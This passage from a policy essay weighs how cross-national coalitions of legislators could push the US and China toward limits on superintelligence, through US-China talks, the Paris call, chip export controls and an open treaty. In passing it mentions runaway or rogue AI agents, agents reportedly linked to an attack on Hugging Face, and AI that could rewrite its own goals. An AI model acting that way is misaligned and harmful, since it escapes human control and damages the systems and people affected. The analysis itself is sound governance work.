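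The network survived because it was legally separate from the company. It appointed new leaders, opened a secretariat in Brussels in 2015 and held a summit at the French National Assembly that December. GLOBE Legislators' *Al Gore, Tokyo Governor, join leaders to celebrate GLOBE 35th Anniversary* reports that the network has since worked with legislators in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Nigeria and Senegal on protecting forests, and marked its 35th anniversary with an event in the British Parliament. The Grantham Research Institute, part of the London School of Economics, has published GLOBE's yearly study of climate laws as an online database since 2015. Researchers can use the database whether or not GLOBE still has an office, so it may be the organisation's most durable product.

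### The parts that broke

| | Grand Committee | IPAC | GLOBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretariat | None; each host supplied its own staff | Small and permanent, reliant on grants | Offices in several countries, until its company became insolvent |
| Shared text | General declarations, with little for members to do at home | A model motion that each chamber reworded | Principles for laws, with advice for chapters |
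| Simultaneous action | Joint hearings | Votes in five chambers within four months | Pressure on European parliaments in 1996; later, mostly summits |
| Replacing members | Failed when the hosts lost their posts | Co-chairs from different parties | Presidents changed regularly, but Estonia's link lapsed for a whole parliament |

The Grand Committee could do without a secretariat as long as someone was willing to host the next meeting. A few thousand pounds of staff time might have been enough to contact new committee chairs after each election. GLOBE, by contrast, had staff who organised a summit for 80 countries, but the company running it could not pay its bills a few months later. An AI coalition that starts with a large annual gathering would be copying GLOBE's most expensive activity, although IPAC has produced votes through the cheaper work of drafting and timing motions.

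Replacing members who leave matters more than it appears to in a coalition's first year. Suppose that a parliamentary contact has a 70% chance of keeping both their seat and their interest in the subject at each election. A coalition with one contact in a parliament then has about a 34% chance of still having that person after three elections (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). With two contacts whose chances are independent, there is a 91% chance that at least one remains after a given election. If the remaining contact recruits a new partner each time, the coalition has about a 75% chance of keeping a contact in that parliament through all three elections. Choosing the two from rival parties should improve the odds further, because a landslide that removes one will often help the other.

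ControlAI has staff and adapts its texts to each parliament, but its supporters remain on separate national lists, and it has not announced a date for them all to seek a vote. It could ask two supporters from different parties in London and two in Ottawa to agree on a motion, find partners in a third parliament, and propose it in all three in the same month. The supporters themselves would need to keep the contacts and the text so the work could continue if ControlAI ran out of money.

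## Could a coalition of lawmakers change what the United States and China do?

The American and Chinese governments have authority over most frontier developers, but no law would oblige either to respond if MPs in London, Ottawa and a third parliament passed the same motion on superintelligence in the same month. An American president loses no votes by disappointing Canadian MPs, and China's leaders face no contested elections. Pressure also works more readily on open political systems. Campaigners can lobby American senators, criticise them in newspapers and, if they are American, vote against them, but they can do none of this to China's leaders. A successful campaign might therefore slow AI development in the United States while China remains free to continue, which is the outcome opponents of limits fear most.

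This objection is hard to answer if a coalition's job is to compel the two governments. A more realistic job is to help officials who already want the same policy but can't get it adopted alone, as foreign demands did at the Bonn summit of 1978. Foreign legislators would need such allies in Washington and Beijing.

### What the midterms changed

Campaigners gained possible allies in Washington in November 2026, when the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) reports that the party took at least 54 Senate seats and, by an Associated Press estimate, about 255 House seats. The table shows what the Democrats could do with those seats from January if every member votes and no Democrat or allied independent defects.

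| Action | Senate votes needed | Republicans needed in the Senate | House votes needed | Republicans needed in the House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill by simple majority | 51 | 0 | 218 | 0 |
| End a filibuster, which most Senate bills must survive | 60 | 6 | No equivalent | – |
| Override a presidential veto | 67 | 13 | 290 | 35 |
| Consent to a treaty | 67 | 13 | No vote | – |

The Senate races in Alaska and Mississippi were still undecided on 4 November, according to The Indian Express's *US midterm election results 2026* (2026). Winning both would have reduced the number from 13 to 11.

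Even the Democrats' votes are uncertain. Sanders and Casar, who sponsored the bills to ban superintelligence, are on the left, while several of the new senators, such as James Talarico of Texas and Roy Cooper of North Carolina, are moderates who won in states Trump had carried. They don't owe their seats to AI campaigners either. Financial Express' *US Midterms 2026* (2026) attributes the Democrats' victory to living costs, tariffs and the war with Iran, although the Future of Life Institute used the headline "The pro-human movement is winning" for its statement on the Senate results.

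The most immediate change is that Democrats will chair the committees that received the two bills from January. The Standard reported that congressional leaders sent the House bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform and the Senate bill to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. As chairs, Democrats can hold hearings on new versions of the bills without any Republican votes. They can also summon the executives of most frontier companies, who live and work in the United States and can't stay away as Mark Zuckerberg did from the British Parliament. A British committee that wanted answers from OpenAI might get further by sending its questions and evidence to an American chair than by issuing its own invitation.

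Congress could also increase funding for AI testing, even if it can't pass a ban. The American government's testing centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to the Associated Press. A president who dislikes international rules might still sign a spending bill that gave the centre more money.

Trump can veto any stronger bill, and he also controls whether a treaty reaches the Senate. Even if 67 senators publicly promised to support a treaty banning superintelligence, they could not vote on it until a president submitted the text. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so an American treaty before then depends on changing his mind.

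### What Trump has ruled out

Trump has spoken against AI regulation, but he has also said he would accept some rules. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. VOA reported that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" at the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen in November. His Executive Order 14409 also rules out mandatory licences for new models. But after meeting Xi Jinping at the same summit, he told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and that he would accept reasonable rules if they didn't "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that he also spoke of "joint guardrails" with China.

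He may have been improvising. If he meant what he said, he rejects rules made by international institutions but would consider a deal with the one rival he takes seriously. A coalition's wording would then matter, because he could easily attack a motion calling for a new UN agency, but if lawmakers asked the United States and China to agree on limits and publish them, they would be requesting something he says he is already pursuing.

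The main argument in Washington against limits on AI is that they would help China. Mike Johnson, then the Republican speaker of the House, said in September that the United States couldn't have a moratorium without losing its competitive edge. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. If he is right, a country that paused would also lose its protection against those attacks.

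How much the United States would lose depends on the length of the pause. Bessent himself thinks China's chip industry is "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If so, the United States could probably stop for six months and still have far more computing power, although Chinese developers might catch up faster in models. The argument is much stronger against a long American ban, which would give China time to close the gap in chips too. It is weak against a ban that both countries observe and can verify.

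Chinese critics make a version of this argument too. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes experts who say that the Americans calling for a slowdown and those refusing one both want to contain China. The suspicion has some basis. In his September essay, Dario Amodei called for both pacing and continued restrictions on chip sales to China. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed his warning about a Chinese lead as fearmongering. Campaigners who propose export controls to enforce a ban will meet the same response in Beijing.

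### Who could take a proposal to Beijing?

China's legislature, the National People's Congress, has the formal powers needed to put an international agreement into effect. Its Standing Committee, which meets between the yearly sessions of the full congress, ratifies treaties and passes most laws. China has no comprehensive AI law yet, but the government said in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on one, which the legislature would have to adopt. Deputies can also submit their own proposals. In 2025 Lei Jun, a deputy and the head of the electronics company Xiaomi, proposed rules on AI that imitates people's faces and voices.

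China's National People's Congress can't oppose the leadership. The Communist Party controls who becomes a deputy and settles major policy before deputies vote, and the full congress has never rejected a bill. A deputy would be unlikely to sign a foreign campaign's statement without approval, and an organisation like ControlAI couldn't simply start writing to deputies and publishing their replies. A foreign non-profit needs an official sponsor and registration with the police to open an office in China. If a group of deputies did sign a text on superintelligence, foreigners should treat it as a message from the government.

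Scientists have more room to discuss details. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of existing institutions that represents China abroad and advises the government. Its leading figures include the former diplomat Fu Ying. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers the leaders' claim to government support credible but says the association's exact relationship with the government is unclear. Unlike the British institute, the association did not appear to test frontier models itself.

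At a forum in Hong Kong around the beginning of December 2026, senior Chinese experts rejected the calls from Amodei and Sam Altman to slow down. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI. But The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that Gao would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Experts discussed a similar limit on self-modification in London in 2025. Gong Ke, another participant, wanted the law to require companies to report incidents. These experts were giving their own opinions, but they are well connected, so their views can help foreign legislators judge which proposals China might consider.

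Third, interparliamentary meetings at the IPU give foreign legislators a regular opportunity to meet Chinese delegates. Members of the Inter-Parliamentary Alliance on China would be poor messengers, because Beijing treats them as enemies and has sanctioned several. An AI coalition that wanted Chinese contacts would have to choose its representatives with this in mind, even if some of its keenest members also belonged to the alliance.

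The Chinese government has taken up AI governance without this help. Xi gave the main speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, where, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, the government promoted an alternative model for global AI development. He has urged the United Nations to take a leading role. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that China also signed the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, which the United States refused to sign. China has given up nothing so far by signing mild texts, and supporting a UN role makes the United States look like the obstacle. These actions don't establish that Xi would stop a Chinese laboratory from training a more powerful model.

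### The American and Chinese officials' dialogue

The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of trade talks between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi visited Washington later that month, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel to report AI incidents to each other. They couldn't agree on a name for the dialogue. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments promised another exchange by the end of November.

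Bessent said he wanted a protocol for major risks such as runaway AI agents and attacks by non-state groups. In the same interview, he blamed OpenAI's managers for the attack on Hugging Face, according to 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. On 10 November he said the next meeting would also cover methods for testing models, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

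United Daily News (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the governments had scheduled the second round for 27 November. But in December The Free Press Journal, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear, and that Bessent and He didn't appear to have met on the subject in Shenzhen.

Trump and Xi did discuss AI there on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes. No written statement from the talks contains the agreement. The Chinese account mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither government has said what counts as human involvement. It could mean that an officer must approve every strike, or only the start of an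 operation in which software chooses hundreds of targets. In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed more narrowly that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more operations, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither side has explained how anyone would monitor it.

There is no sign that foreign lawmakers brought about the talks. Bessent cited rogue agents and cyberattacks, and the trade negotiations gave both governments a convenient place to discuss them. Members of Congress can still use the talks to ask whether the incident channel exists, who answers it, and whether OpenAI's agents would have triggered an alert in July. Bessent would find their questions harder to ignore than a motion from a foreign legislature.

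### The Paris call

While American and Chinese officials prepared for Shenzhen, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 politicians, executives and researchers on 9 November, which led to the "Paris call for AI safety and security". Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it. According to BetaKit, ten AI companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Canada's Cohere. Microsoft signed too.

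The United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the call's first signatories, although Bessent took part in the meeting. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone also took part but did not join the first signatories. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. This may explain her decision. The call remains open, so any of these countries and companies could still sign.

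According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories promised that developers will publish the known risks of their most advanced models, let qualified outsiders evaluate the models, and build in ways to shut them down. The evaluations will cover loss of control as well as cyberattacks and weapons. Governments will create confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. None of these commitments stops a company from training a larger model. The declaration, published on the Prime Minister of Canada's website as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), opens by describing AI as an unprecedented driver of progress.

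*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French campaign group CeSIA said the call lacked teeth. The French announcement included no timetable or penalties. Legislators in the six countries could supply some of both, because governments usually need new laws to change liability or protect whistleblowers. A Dutch or Canadian MP who proposed such a law would be asking ministers to keep a promise they made.

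The signatures suggest that lawmakers' campaigns didn't help to produce the call. Britain didn't sign it, although more than 125 of its lawmakers support ControlAI's statement, while Canada signed with just over 30 supporters. Security incidents better explain the call's timing and the promises about early warnings and shutdowns. But they don't explain how the effort began, because the French presidency traces it to talks between political leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit on 17 June, almost a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

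The companies may have had more influence than either. In September Altman and Amodei asked the UN Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents, according to a *Statement* by Aguirre (2026) of the Future of Life Institute. The Paris call contains both, and nothing in it resembles the ban that ControlAI wants. Many governments already favoured testing and disclosure, so the match is only weak evidence of the companies' influence. But the companies could sign the text on the day it appeared, which is relevant to lawmakers who want stricter limits.

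### Burnham's compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. Andy Burnham's plan for a "Manchester compact" has one advantage over the Paris call, which is that the United States and China both belong to the G20. But G20 leaders normally decide by consensus, so a text that includes both countries would have to satisfy a US president who opposes global rules. Burnham could go ahead without him, as G20 leaders did in Johannesburg in 2025 when they adopted a declaration despite a US boycott of the summit. A compact adopted that way would leave out the government with authority over most frontier AI companies.

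The order of events gives campaigners a somewhat better claim in Britain than in Paris. On 9 November, almost two months after the letter from MPs and peers, Burnham's office said he would put AI at the forefront of the G20 presidency. The cyberattack that forced the work and pensions ministry to take services offline happened in the last full week of November, and Burnham later called it AI-enabled. It came too late to have prompted the plan, but it made the plan easier to defend.

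However, earlier incidents or advice from officials could have prompted it. The AI Security Institute told Burnham that it had no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A prime minister with that advice and an approaching G20 presidency might well have connected the two without help from backbenchers.

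Burnham admits that the world can't wait until the summit in November 2027. MPs could hold him to that by asking for a draft of the compact early in the year. They may have no other formal part in the process, since the compact probably wouldn't be a treaty.

### Control over chips

Middle powers could try to penalise the development of superintelligence instead of asking the United States and China to stop. The Netherlands has the most obvious means, because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that produce advanced chips. Its parliament could require ministers by law to refuse licences to export these machines, and permission to service those already installed, unless the chipmaker using them agreed not to supply anyone training superintelligence. Taiwan's legislature could impose a similar condition on TSMC's exports, which would control the supply of chips more directly.

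The United States and China would retaliate quickly. ASML's most advanced machines use light sources made in California, so the US government could stop the company from building them. Taiwan depends on American weapons. China might respond as it did in autumn 2025, when the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, and China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories. Carmakers in several countries ran short of parts, and the Dutch government suspended its order within weeks.

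The main weakness is that the countries with this power are among the least able to use it against their protector. Existing data centres would also keep running, because withholding ASML's machines only reduces the supply of chips later. A country that loses access will try to replace what it has lost. The United States lets China buy Nvidia's H200 chips under licence, yet Bessent says Chinese orders have been few because Chinese companies are building their own supply. Chip controls could allow time for negotiations, but they would become less effective the longer the negotiations lasted.

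### Conditions on market access

Parliaments in countries without a chip industry could still bar companies from their markets for training a prohibited system anywhere in the world. Aguirre wants every country to exclude companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. In the EU, the Commission would have to propose a regulation, and the Parliament and the member states' governments would have to pass it. A single country would need an ordinary statute, with powers to inspect a foreign company's records or to presume the company guilty if it refused inspection.

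If the United States retaliated, it would probably use tariffs, which its commerce secretary has already linked to Europe's digital rules. Washington could also respond to a threat to stop buying American AI by withdrawing the models first, as it did with Anthropic's. Losing access would do more harm after an attack like the one on Britain's work and pensions ministry, when officials would want the best available tools for defence.

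The penalty may also be too small. Suppose a company thinks superintelligence would be worth $1 trillion to it and gives itself a 5% chance of success. Its expected gain is $50 billion. If leaving the coalition's markets cost it $10 billion a year in profit, it could stay out for five years before the loss matched that gain. These numbers are invented, but a company that believes its own forecasts might accept exclusion for similar reasons. A company that needs European revenue to pay for next year's data centre would be more vulnerable. Market rules would do less against Chinese developers that release their models for anyone to download, because a government can't easily block a file that its citizens already have.

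### A treaty that others can join later

Third, willing governments could write a treaty now and leave it open for the United States and China to join. Each parliament would have to approve it under its own rules and make it a domestic offence to develop whatever the treaty prohibits. This option would provoke the mildest retaliation, since the members would mostly restrict themselves. American officials would still probably discourage allies from joining, as NATO's nuclear powers have done with the nuclear weapons ban.

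The treaty's main weakness is that it wouldn't stop anyone from building a prohibited system in California or Shenzhen until the United States and China joined. Drafters can't remove that weakness, but they can avoid the kind of entry-into-force rule that has held up the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Members could apply testing, reporting and inspection rules among themselves immediately, and delay only the most expensive obligations until the United States and China ratify.

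They would also need to write something those two governments might one day accept. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* argues that targeting security risks may be more practical than trying to govern AI broadly, and that other states can help build consensus between the major powers. Recent statements suggest where to begin. Bessent wants a protocol for rogue agents, and Gong Ke wants the two countries to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. Neither government has published such a definition. The Norwegian or Canadian government could bring American and Chinese scientists together to write one, and legislators there could ask for funding and a deadline.

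A shared definition of an accident would give inspectors and negotiators a common starting point, and it would require only concessions that Trump has already described as reasonable. It falls far short of a ban on superintelligence, and some campaigners would see it as a distraction, but the ban could go into a separate protocol. Coalition members could then press their own governments to sign both, knowing that the larger powers might accept the definition years before they would consider the ban.
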